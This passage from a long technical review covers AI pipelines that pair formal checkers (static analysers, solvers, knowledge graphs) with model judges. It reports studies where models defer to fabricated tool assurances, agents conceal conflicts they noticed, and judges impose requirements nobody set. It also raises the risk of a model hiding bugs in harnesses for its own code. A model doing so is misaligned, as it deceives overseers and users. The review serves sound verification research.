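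Some of the labels may also be wrong. They come from earlier studies, and the researchers checked them further by hand. However, people had previously dismissed real bugs in this collection. If any of the 102 dismissed "false alarms" was a real bug, the study would have counted a false acceptance as a success.

The more basic limitation is that nobody has proved that a harness that passes validation preserves the bug. Eva's guarantee covers only the harness, and the three checks test for only certain differences between the harness and the real program. For example, the input check can miss restrictions that link several inputs. Li and Pei describe two bugs in the I2C drivers that depend on such links, because they occur only when two inputs meet certain conditions at the same time. The path check confirms that Eva reached the reported points, but not that the untrusted value travelled through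 them.

The trusted base also includes the hand-written models that stand in for parts of the kernel and the code that matches Eva's alarms to the original warning. An error in either could make EVIDENT dismiss a real bug, even if the AI model made no errors.

Finally, Li and colleagues assume that the model is trying to build a faithful harness, and they exclude deliberate evasion from their scope. That is reasonable for warnings about code that people wrote, but harder to justify when a model builds harnesses for its own code, because it might benefit from hiding a bug. Someone using EVIDENT in that setting would at least want a different model to build the harness, and would need to test the checks against harnesses designed to fool them.

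### Reviewing the warnings that remain

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for people, of which 40 were real bugs and 58 were false alarms. Li and colleagues examined the 58 false alarms and found that some had more than one cause. In 22, the code contained enough information to rule out the error, but Eva's analysis was too imprecise to do so. In 21, the stand-in for a called function left out something the real function guaranteed. In nine, the harness skipped a check that the calling code would have made. Better stand-ins and harnesses that start earlier in the chain of calls could therefore raise coverage without giving the model a larger role in the decision.

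A model can still help with the remaining warnings by explaining them. Du and colleagues report that model explanations cut the average time to check a warning at Tencent from about 10 minutes to about 3, and that even partly inaccurate explanations helped reviewers find the problem faster. At those rates, reviewing the 98 warnings would take about 5 hours instead of 16, while reviewing the 59 that BugLens left would take about 10 hours without explanations. Explaining warnings could therefore save more time than letting the model dismiss them, without automatically hiding any bugs.

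Explanations could still lead a reviewer to dismiss a real bug, especially when they sound as convincing as the argument about the guard in the audio driver. EVIDENT saves each harness with Eva's results, so a reviewer can also see which line still raises an alarm and what range of values Eva computed for the input there. In the audio driver, that range includes negative values, which would show the reviewer that the guard was not enough.

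## Checking factual claims with databases, solvers and models

A static analyser examines the program itself, but a fact-checker can only compare a claim with a record of the world, such as a database or a source document. Even when the comparison is exact, the record may be wrong, out of date or incomplete.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Why the claim may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a knowledge graph | The graph contains a matching entry | The entry is wrong or old |
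| Comparison of dates and identifiers | The claim matches the source document | The source document has the error |
| Arithmetic | The result follows from the numbers | One of the numbers is wrong |
| Logical entailment | The claim follows from the premises | One of the premises is false |

Each of these checks can guarantee something narrow, such as that a report gives the same serial number as the form it summarises, but none can guarantee that a claim about the world is true.

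### Wrong entries and missing ones

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Hawaii). DBpedia, a large public graph, takes its facts from Wikipedia. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) compared about 600,000 of its triples with DBpedia's schema, which states what types of thing each relation should connect. A triple giving Baghdad as someone's occupation would fail, because Baghdad is a city. For 1,000 randomly chosen subjects, 14% of triples contradicted the schema and 43% fully matched it, averaged across topics. The rest lacked the type information needed for the test.

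These figures don't show how many entries are false. Some true entries failed because the schema defines a relation too narrowly. An entry with the wrong city as someone's birthplace would pass.

A missing entry is even weaker evidence. If a knowledge graph has no birthplace for a person, the claim that she was born in Lyon may still be true, so the lookup should return "undecided". Treating a claim as false because it has no matching entry makes sense only when the record is complete, as a shop's list of its own orders might be.

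A database entry that differs from a claim doesn't always refute it. People can have several employers, so finding one doesn't rule out another. For a birthplace, "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" can both be right. To refute a claim, the checker must establish that the relation allows only one value and that the two values conflict.

### Matching dates and identifiers

Sigloch and Benzmüller's damage-report system compares the values in a report with those in its source. It checks for values that appear only in the report, which may be hallucinations, and values that appear only in the source, which may be omissions. The system treats 03.11.2024 and 2024-11-03 as the same date, but flags an identifier that differs from the source. The date match assumes that 03.11.2024 puts the day first, since it would otherwise mean 11 March.

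In tests, the system found 90% of missing values but only 65% of missing statements in free text. Although the program compares values exactly, it probably missed some invented ones because it must first find each value in the text by matching a pattern for its type. If a model garbles an identifier so badly that it no longer fits the pattern, the program never compares it. Having the model write dates and identifiers in separate fields would remove much of this problem.

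### Consulting the graph first

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, built a pipeline that searches the web only when a knowledge graph isn't enough:

1. A program identifies the people, places and things in the claim and finds them in DBpedia.
2. It collects the triples that directly involve them, and a ranking model keeps the five most relevant.
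3. A language model compares the claim with these triples and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".
4. If the answer is "not enough information", a model writes three to five web searches. The ranking model keeps the five best snippets, and a model gives the final verdict.

Only the knowledge graph lookup is formal. A model decides whether the retrieved triples support the claim, so the verdict can be wrong even when the graph is accurate.

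The researchers tested the pipeline on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia. In the table, precision is the share of definite verdicts that were right, recall is the share of claims that received the right verdict, and F1 combines the two. All three are averages over true and false claims.

| Evidence used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o mini alone) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
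| Graph only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Graph, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Graph, then web with a second type of model | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.927 |

The graph stage covered about 77% of claims, and the other 23% went to the web. This fallback raised recall from 0.734 to as much as 0.926, but searching the web for every claim did almost as well. With GPT-4o mini throughout, checking the graph first improved F1 by only 0.008, which could easily be chance with 1,000 claims. The clearer benefit was avoiding about three-quarters of the web searches.

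The graph's higher precision doesn't show that it is more reliable than web search either, because the graph settled only the claims for which it had relevant entries. Web search might have been just as accurate on those.

If the graph stage settled 77% of claims and was wrong on 5.6% of those, its mistakes affected about 4% of all claims. The best pipeline in the table was wrong on about 7%, so by a rough estimate, half of its errors came from the graph stage. Those claims never reached the fallback, so a better web search could not have corrected them.

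Coverage would probably be lower elsewhere, because both DBpedia and the FEVER claims come from Wikipedia. The test also left out the claims that FEVER labels "not enough information", and accuracy was 70.2% with those included. Kolli and colleagues argue that many of these labels are wrong. They took 150 such claims for which the system had found evidence, and at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient for over 70% of them. However, this is weak evidence about claims for which the system found nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that the system has no proper way to indicate that evidence is missing.

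### An agent with two sources, and a graph with no fallback

*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent decides when to look beyond the graph. The system starts with triples from Wikidata, another public graph. The agent can then follow more links, search the web or give a verdict. The system turns useful web sentences into new triples and adds them to its working graph, but treats the original entries as more reliable.

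The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims. HOVER contains Wikipedia claims that require several facts to check, and LIAR-New and AVeriTeC contain claims from public debate.

| Evidence used | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Web only | 79.6% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
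| Both, in fixed steps | 85.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Both, chosen by the agent | 91.9% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

The graph helped most on FEVER. On AVeriTeC, the full system beat web search by less than a percentage point, and adding the graph in fixed steps lowered accuracy. The paper's main results give different scores for the full system, 72.8% on HOVER and 81.3% on LIAR-New. FIRE, an earlier system that uses text searches, scored 72.8% on LIAR-New, so the new system is either well ahead of FIRE or slightly behind it, depending on which score is correct.

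In 64.8% of its failures on FEVER, the agent gave a verdict from the initial graph without looking further. This fits the estimate for Kolli and colleagues' pipeline, where many errors also came from claims that the graph seemed to settle. On LIAR-New and AVeriTeC, by contrast, the agent had requested a web search because the graph was insufficient in at least three-quarters of the failures.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores medical answers without any fallback. GPT-4o breaks an answer into claims, each a triple of two terms and the relation between them. The system matches the terms to UMLS, a medical resource with 3.4 million concepts, and finds the shortest path between the two terms in each claim. A claim scores higher if the relations on this path resemble the one it states, and lower if the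 path runs through very general concepts. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

These scores correlated at about 0.70 with clinicians' ratings, higher than any other automatic method tested, though the answers covered only 16 questions. Performance fell when the researchers deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% false links.

If the system can't match a term, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average. This avoids marking a claim false just because the database lacks an entry, but it can hide a serious error. Suppose an answer makes nine well-supported claims and a tenth about a drug that doesn't exist. The invented drug has no match in UMLS, so the answer gets the same score as it would without the tenth claim. A pipeline that uses such scores should report how many claims it left out and send those claims to an AI judge or a person.

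### Claims that follow logically but mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a claim can follow logically from true premises and still mislead, because people infer more from it than the logic allows. Their examples all start from the premise "Tariffs for France will go up 10%."

| Claim that follows from the premise | What readers tend to infer |
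|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up 10% | Other countries' tariffs may go up |
| The premise stated twice in one sentence, joined by "and" | There will be two increases |
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10% | If interest rates decrease, tariffs won't go up |
| If tariffs for France do not go up, French goods will flood the market | If tariffs go up, French goods won't flood the market |
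| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10% | It is possible that they won't |

The two "if" claims follow because standard logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false or B is true, even if A and B are unrelated. Few people would write the repeated sentence, but officials and journalists do write sentences like the others. Word order can also mislead, as in "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", which suggests that the fight came first. The order makes no difference in logic, so the sentence would pass even if John had decided before the fight.

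Chan and colleagues propose a method called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, and a logical checker tests each one. The claim's score depends on how many of them pass. The researchers also argue against training the language model to reason strictly by formal logic, since that could make it worse at predicting what people infer.

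The paper doesn't test this method, and the scoring again wrongly treats missing information as evidence against a claim. For example, a reader might infer from the statement "Tariffs for France will rise" that French wine will cost more. If the database has nothing on wine prices, the statement loses points even though it isn't misleading.

A simpler response is to keep the logical check and have a judge separately decide whether the claim misleads. Chan and colleagues object that requiring a claim to pass both tests would reject reasonable statements that don't strictly follow. For example, people told that the US Federal Reserve might raise interest rates reasonably conclude that it might not, but this doesn't follow in formal logic.

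That objection holds only if the logical checker must accept or reject every claim. A checker that can return "undecided" would leave the statement about the Federal Reserve to the judge. The judge could also flag a claim as misleading without disputing that it follows from the premises. But Chan and colleagues are right that a pipeline shouldn't label a claim "verified" for readers just because it passed a logical check.

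### What a solver adds when a judge finds just as much

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared several kinds of checker on 832 sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property. For example, the rules must never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together, or they must keep a patient's unmet social need on record across visits until someone resolves it. Of the rule sets, 612 violated their property and 220 satisfied it.

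The solver Z3 looks for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the researchers run the rules on that input to confirm the violation. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. If it can't decide within its limits, the correct result is "undecided", although this never happened in the final tests.

| Method | Violations called safe | False alarms | Average time per rule set |
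|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 6 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 43 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Z3 and GPT-5.5 both found all 612 violations. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gave 17 unsound verdicts, all on items designed to be computationally hard. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets, and their majority vote found 16 of the 20 violations.

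When Z3 and GPT-5.5 both report a violation, the solver adds little certainty, because each supplies an input that breaks the property and anyone can run the rules on it. The solver adds more when the verdict is "safe". Z3's verdict then rests on a proof about the possible inputs, while GPT-5.5's rests on its record of missing none of 612 violations. On similar rules, GPT-5.5's true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and it could be higher on harder rules. Z3 was also about 2,000 times faster, so a hospital could recheck its rules after every change.

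Rule sets this small can be checked without a solver. The researchers found the right answers by running the rules on every possible input or, for sequences of visits, by exploring every state the rules could reach. A solver becomes more useful when there are too many possibilities to check one by one.

The researchers also found a bug that had briefly made their verifier report a timeout as "holds". They caught it by comparing the verifier's verdicts with the known answers. Someone checking new rules would have no such answers, so it is worth testing beforehand that a timeout always produces "undecided".

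The study also tested rules from published medical guidelines. Under one rule, a pregnant patient needs urgent treatment if either of two blood pressure readings is severely high. When the researchers changed "or" to "and" in the rules, Z3 found a case in which a patient would go untreated. Z3 caught the error because the safety property still had the correct "or". If the property had contained the same mistake, the faulty rules would have passed. The proof also doesn't cover the patient's data, so correct rules can still recommend a dangerous combination if a record omits a drug that the patient takes.

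### Which part of a fact-checker fails most

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each stage of a fact-checker. Their system retrieves passages and selects up to eight. A judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, gives a verdict, and a program then applies fixed rules to it. For example, if the judge answers "supported" but marks no passage as supporting the claim, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

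The researchers checked 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The system searched small stores of evidence that human annotators had picked out in one test, and all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages in the other. The table covers errors on claims for which annotators had identified evidence.

| What went wrong | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
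| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence there, but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved, but not selected | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to find, nearly all the errors came after retrieval. With the full collections, the evidence was missing or not retrieved in 65 of the 90 errors. Retrieval may not have caused all 65, because other pages might have been enough to judge the claim. All 37 cases in the first row are AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked a page that the annotators had cited, but the system still judged more than a third of such claims correctly.

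The table leaves out 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". The system gave that answer for 49 of them with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. The other 51 made up most of its 78 errors on Wikipedia claims, and for 48 of them it answered "supported" or "refuted". Some of these 48 verdicts may be right, since Kolli and colleagues found evidence for many claims with this label, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check them.

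The fixed rules caused errors too, because a rule can run exactly as written and still be a poor test of whether a verdict is justified. Of the 37 verdicts they changed with the full collections, 20 had been right and only six were corrected. The most harmful rule in the small-store test called for an extra review of claims that report what someone said. It looked for words such as "states", so it also sent the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" for review.

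With the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" to 33 claims that had a definite answer and complete evidence. The rules caused 18 of these errors and the judge caused 15. In four of its 15, the judge failed to take an arithmetic or evaluative step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. Ordinary code could do the division once a model had picked out the right numbers.

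More elaborate searching did not solve these problems. An agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim on the full collections, while a single search took about one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main tests used one small model and the same 293 claims that the researchers had used while developing the system, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Developers can measure them for their own system by saving the passages that reach the judge and recording its verdict before and after the rules are applied. They would then know whether to improve the search, the judge or the rules.

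## Resolving disagreements between checker and judge

In the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, fixed rules could overrule the judge, and 20 of the 37 verdicts they changed had been right. Always siding with the judge is no safer, since every model to which Li and colleagues gave the last word on static-analysis warnings dismissed confirmed bugs. The right response depends on why the two disagree. When a judge objects to work that a checker has passed, there are four likely explanations:

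- The judge is wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges often add requirements nobody set, such as particular wording.
- The specification leaves out something the judge noticed, such as the missing hotel nights in the Paris example.
- Someone has used the tool outside its assumptions. A proof about lists of whole numbers guarantees nothing about a list of fractions.
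- The tool has a bug, like the one that let Lean's kernel accept a false theorem.

A reviewer can usually tell these apart by starting with the judge's objection. If the objection is inaccurate, or concerns something nobody required, the judge is wrong. If it holds up, the reviewer should look at whether the specification forbids what the judge found. If it doesn't, the specification has a gap. If it does, the checker should have rejected the work, so the reviewer should examine the checker's assumptions and the facts it received, then run a second checker.

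### What each pair of verdicts establishes

In the table below, "refutes" means that the checker found a specific violation. A warning or a failed search for a proof counts as "undecided" because it may have several causes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested model-written specifications on programs known to be wrong and concluded that a failed verification is "only a coarse signal". The program might be faulty, the specification might demand too much, or the tool might have run out of time.

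| Checker | Judge | What the pair establishes | What stands for now | Who looks next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Approves | The formal property holds, and the judge noticed nothing else | Pass | Nobody, apart from random audits |
| Passes | Objects | The formal property holds, but the work may break a requirement missing from the specification | Pass, or hold if the stakes are high | Whoever maintains the specification |
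| Refutes | Approves | The work breaks the specification, which may be too strict | Reject | The producer, then the specification's maintainer if the violation looks harmless |
| Refutes | Objects | The work breaks the specification, and the judge may have found a different fault | Reject | The producer |
| Undecided | Approves | Nothing formal | The judge's approval, if the pipeline lets judges decide | Random audits |
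| Undecided | Objects | Nothing formal, but a possible fault | Hold | A person |

All of this assumes that the checker's trusted base is correct. If it is, a judge's objection cannot invalidate a proof and can only show that the wrong statement was proved.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications of programming-contest problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Some of the specifications accepted wrong answers, and others rejected correct ones. One problem requires pairs of numbers that share no common factor. GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6. A judge that objected to this pair would be right, even though the checker had passed it. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that rejected correct answers, so a judge would be right to approve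 work that the checker had refuted. Even then, the rejection should stand until someone has examined the violation, which is often quick because the checker has already identified a specific case.

### How much weight an objection deserves

Suppose 10,000 items pass the checker and 1% of them are bad because of a translation gap. The judge objects to 70% of the bad items and 10% of the good ones.

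| | Bad items | Good items | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge objects | 70 | 990 | 6.6% |
| Judge doesn't object | 30 | 8,910 | 0.3% |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an item is bad after an objection is

P(bad | objection) = (0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.066

An objection therefore makes an item almost seven times as likely to be bad, but 93% of objections are still mistaken. Whether to block the item depends on the harm from passing a bad item, *L*, and the harm from blocking a good one, *H*. Blocking every item the judge objects to prevents 70*L* of harm and causes 990*H*, so it is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 14 times *H*.

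If an agent is about to delete a customer's records, *L* is enormous and *H* may be a few minutes' delay, so an objection should block the deletion until someone has looked. If the item is a draft that people can correct later, it should go ahead while the objection opens a review of the specification. The reviewer would examine about 15 objections for each bad item found, so reviewing each objection is worthwhile if missing a bad item is worse than doing 15 reviews. Otherwise, it is enough to record objections and investigate when several concern the same requirement.

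Reviewing the specification is often more useful than these figures suggest, because one gap can affect many items. If 50 of the 70 bad items were trips with a missing night's accommodation, correcting one formula would fix all 50 and any future cases.

The share of bad items matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 527 of its own specifications, 191 of which tests had found faulty. The judge objected to 74% of the faulty ones and 8% of the others, close to the rates in the example. But because 36% of the specifications were faulty, 85% of its objections were correct. With these figures, blocking would be worthwhile even if blocking a good specification did five times as much harm as accepting a bad one. The judge's approval was also less reliable, since 14% of the specifications it approved were faulty. The tests may have missed some faults,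 so a few of the objections counted as mistaken could have been right.

Asking the judge for a concrete case can make its objections more reliable. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for contradictions in documents that set out how AI models should behave. When a model reported contradictions directly, it often overlooked nearby exceptions that resolved them. The researchers then required it to describe a situation in which the rules conflict, argue that no response could satisfy them all, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. This reduced false reports and lowered the cost of each confirmed contradiction from $15.82 to $11.12. In the example above, suppose that with a similar requirement the judge objected to only 50% of bad items and 2% of good ones. One in five objections would then be correct, but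 the judge would miss 50 bad items instead of 30.

### How judges respond to a tool's claims

The calculation assumes that the judge would object just as often if it knew that the checker had passed the work. Liu and Gao (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Trusting the Tool*. They used 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its corrected version. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits, each to determine whether one function was vulnerable.

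Most audits included notes from an analyser that Liu and Gao built. It lists risky operations, such as reading from an array, with the checks that protect them and any that seem to be missing. The researchers also fabricated two kinds of note. A false assurance describes a check that the vulnerable function doesn't have, and a false alarm lists as missing a check that the corrected function has. One false assurance cited line 12 as the check that a number isn't negative, but line 12 contained only `return -1;`. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of having notes at all.

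Showing all the true notes improved accuracy by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.07 for deepseek-chat). The table shows how false notes affected the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes → false assurances | Corrected functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
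| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning (smaller sample) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and raised it in two. A false alarm led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, and it often found it and cleared the function. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

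Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, which leaves a false alarm little room to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts under false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts under false alarms)

Both rises are relative to true notes. Liu and Gao defined this measure after seeing the first four configurations, then wrote down a hypothesis and tested it on the other seven. False assurances raised "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models. They published their plan only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify when they wrote it.

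One possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to disprove, because the model must show that a check is missing rather than find one that is there. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so in the audits it had mostly failed to check the notes. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim in 48 of the functions with false alarms but only 36 of those with false assurances.

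The size of the effect is also uncertain. On a later set of 300 pairs, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's score by 6 points, which could be chance, and lowered qwen-plus's by 11, although qwen-plus had seemed unaffected before. The functions were short and shown in isolation. Most configurations ran without extended reasoning, and none used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A judge can reasonably trust a sound checker's passes and question its alarms, since only the passes carry a guarantee. But when a judge reviews passed work, its job is to find problems the guarantee doesn't cover, so it adds very little if it stops looking once it learns of the guarantee.

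### Verifying the tool's claims separately

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make models check assurances. The table gives the change in the share of vulnerable functions found when the notes contained false assurances.

| Remedy | Model and test | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | deepseek-chat, initial set | +11 points |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, initial set | +18 |
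| The same rewording | deepseek-chat, new functions | +8, not significant |
| Audit first without notes, then reconsider with them | deepseek-chat, development set | +5 |
| Check each note in a separate call and remove refuted ones | deepseek-chat, development set | +6 |
| Check each note in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | deepseek-chat, development set | +13 |
| The same separate check | deepseek-chat, final test | +12 |
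| The same separate check | qwen-plus, final test | +6, not significant |

The rewording looked best at first, partly because the researchers had chosen it using the same functions on which they measured it. After it failed to replicate, they developed further remedies on one set of functions and tested the best one once on a different set. The 12-point gain in that final test, from 54% to 66%, is therefore much more credible than the earlier 18-point gain.

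The separate check didn't affect deepseek-chat's accuracy when the notes were true. With qwen-plus, detection under true notes fell by 5 points, which could be chance. Removing refuted notes helped less than showing them, perhaps because the auditor can see from a contradicted assurance exactly where a check is missing. This might also explain why deepseek-chat gained 12 points when it had lost only about 6 to the false assurances.

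Deleting all the tool's assurances didn't help. Detection didn't change on functions with false assurances, and it fell by 10 points on functions with true, relevant notes. Printing the source line that each note cited didn't help either, even where the line plainly contradicted the note.

### When the tool's output is true but incomplete

When a sound checker passes something, the pass is more likely to cover too little than to be false. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a search tool that returns at most 20 documents. The tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, and a verifier that compared the agent's answer with this output would have found no error. Labeling such results with their limits reduced the rate of unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimates by 62 to 92 percentage points, but labels didn't stop agents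 from confusing two numbering systems.

A checker could state its limits in the same way. For the `pick` function, the output might read "no reads outside the list for any whole number *n*; nothing else checked" instead of "verified".

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges can compensate for gaps in a record. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced, given the titles, dates and abstracts of both. With a correct record of replacements, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. A lookup would miss all 24, and only the judge could catch them.

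| Judge | Caught with no record | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The record made every judge worse on these cases. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, made little difference. The warning restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. With the record alone, GPT-5.5 objected to none of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the warning it objected to eight, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record instead of weighing it against the texts. The test covers one kind of document and one kind of error, and how much worse each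 judge did depended partly on which replacements the researchers deleted.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often ignored a supplied reference answer when it conflicted with what they already believed. This tendency could make a judge more independent of a faulty checker, but it could equally make the judge reject a correct one. Either way, a judge's verdict is harder to interpret when the judge has seen the checker's verdict.

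### Having the judge rule first

The most direct way to prevent deference is to hide the checker's verdict until the judge has ruled. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing an earlier verdict affects a judge. GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages for compliance, either with no earlier verdict or with a wrong label presented as one. On 219 messages, the wrong labels lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, and it switched to the label shown in 10% of the cases it had got right without them. On 222 other messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong, showing GPT-4.1 that classifier's label reduced the share it corrected from 22% to 11%.

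Telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but didn't reduce their effect in a separate test with numerical scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant earlier verdicts.

A fresh attempt can also do better than checking an existing answer. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 data-analysis tasks in which the first relevant tool result was wrong. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of tasks. A second attempt that checked the first answer succeeded on 90%, and a second attempt made without access to the first answer succeeded on 100%. Some of this difference may come from the automatic scoring, because human raters scored both kinds of second attempt at 100% on a sample of 20 tasks.

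The quality of the evidence mattered more. In a related test with public data, both methods succeeded at least 47 of 48 times when the new evidence was correct, and never when it was corrupted. A judge that rules first should therefore work from the original instruction and the source material, not from facts that the checker's pipeline extracted.

Ruling first makes a judge less accurate when it is confident and wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves before grading someone else's answer. The judges caught more errors when their own answer was right, but graded less accurately when it was wrong. Ruling first is also not enough if the judge can revise its verdict afterward. In Liu and Gao's version, the model saw the notes later in the same conversation, and detection under false assurances rose by only 5 points.

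A pipeline could combine these findings as follows:

1. The judge rules on the work without seeing the checker's verdict, and the pipeline saves its ruling.
2. A program compares the two verdicts.
3. If they differ, a separate model call checks each claim by the tool and the judge against the work itself.
4. The reviewer receives both original verdicts and the results of that check.

None of these studies tested the full sequence. In the Bayesian example, the verdicts differ on 1,060 of the 10,000 passed items, so the third step would add only about 11% to the number of model calls.

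### Using disagreements to repair specifications

A pipeline can use a disagreement only if the judge reports it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the tool results given to 14 models. When the models adopted a corrupted result from a web search or a program they had run, they warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers. Yet in at least 88% of the cases where two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from a program, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning.

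Judges can fail to report a disagreement partly because the reply format gives them no option to do so. Shah and colleagues added an option for judges to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 gaps, most of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges used it three times at most, so the option is worth adding but isn't sufficient. Comparing separate verdicts in code avoids relying on the judge to report the conflict.

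For each disagreement, the log should contain both verdicts, the judge's reason, the version of the specification and the assumptions behind the checker's result. After the review, someone should add which of the four explanations was correct. If most confirmed cases involve one formula, its maintainer knows what to rewrite, and if most are judge errors of the same type, the judge's instructions need work.

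Each confirmed gap should also become a permanent test. For example, any corrected version of the number-pairing specification must reject the pair 3 and 6. These tests are valuable because specifications often accept too much. In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, 77% of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should, but only 58% also rejected the invalid inputs and wrong outputs in the tests. Many of those tests came from contestants trying to break each other's programs. After the specification is corrected, the maintainer should rerun the checker on work that passed under the old version, since other items may have the same fault.

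A person should approve each change to the specification. If it changed automatically in response to the judge's objections, the judge's mistakes would become formal rules, and the checker would guarantee compliance with them.

The log will not include faults that both the checker and the judge missed, so the pipeline still needs random audits. In the Bayesian example, auditing 1,000 of the 8,940 items that neither flagged would find about three of the 30 bad ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain.

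## Where faults collect in partly verified software

A new pipeline has no log of past failures to learn from, but verified software has a longer history. Large programs rarely have proofs for every part, so developers have combined proved and unproved code for years, and researchers have searched these programs for bugs. The unproved code is much like the fallback region, because the guarantee doesn't cover it.

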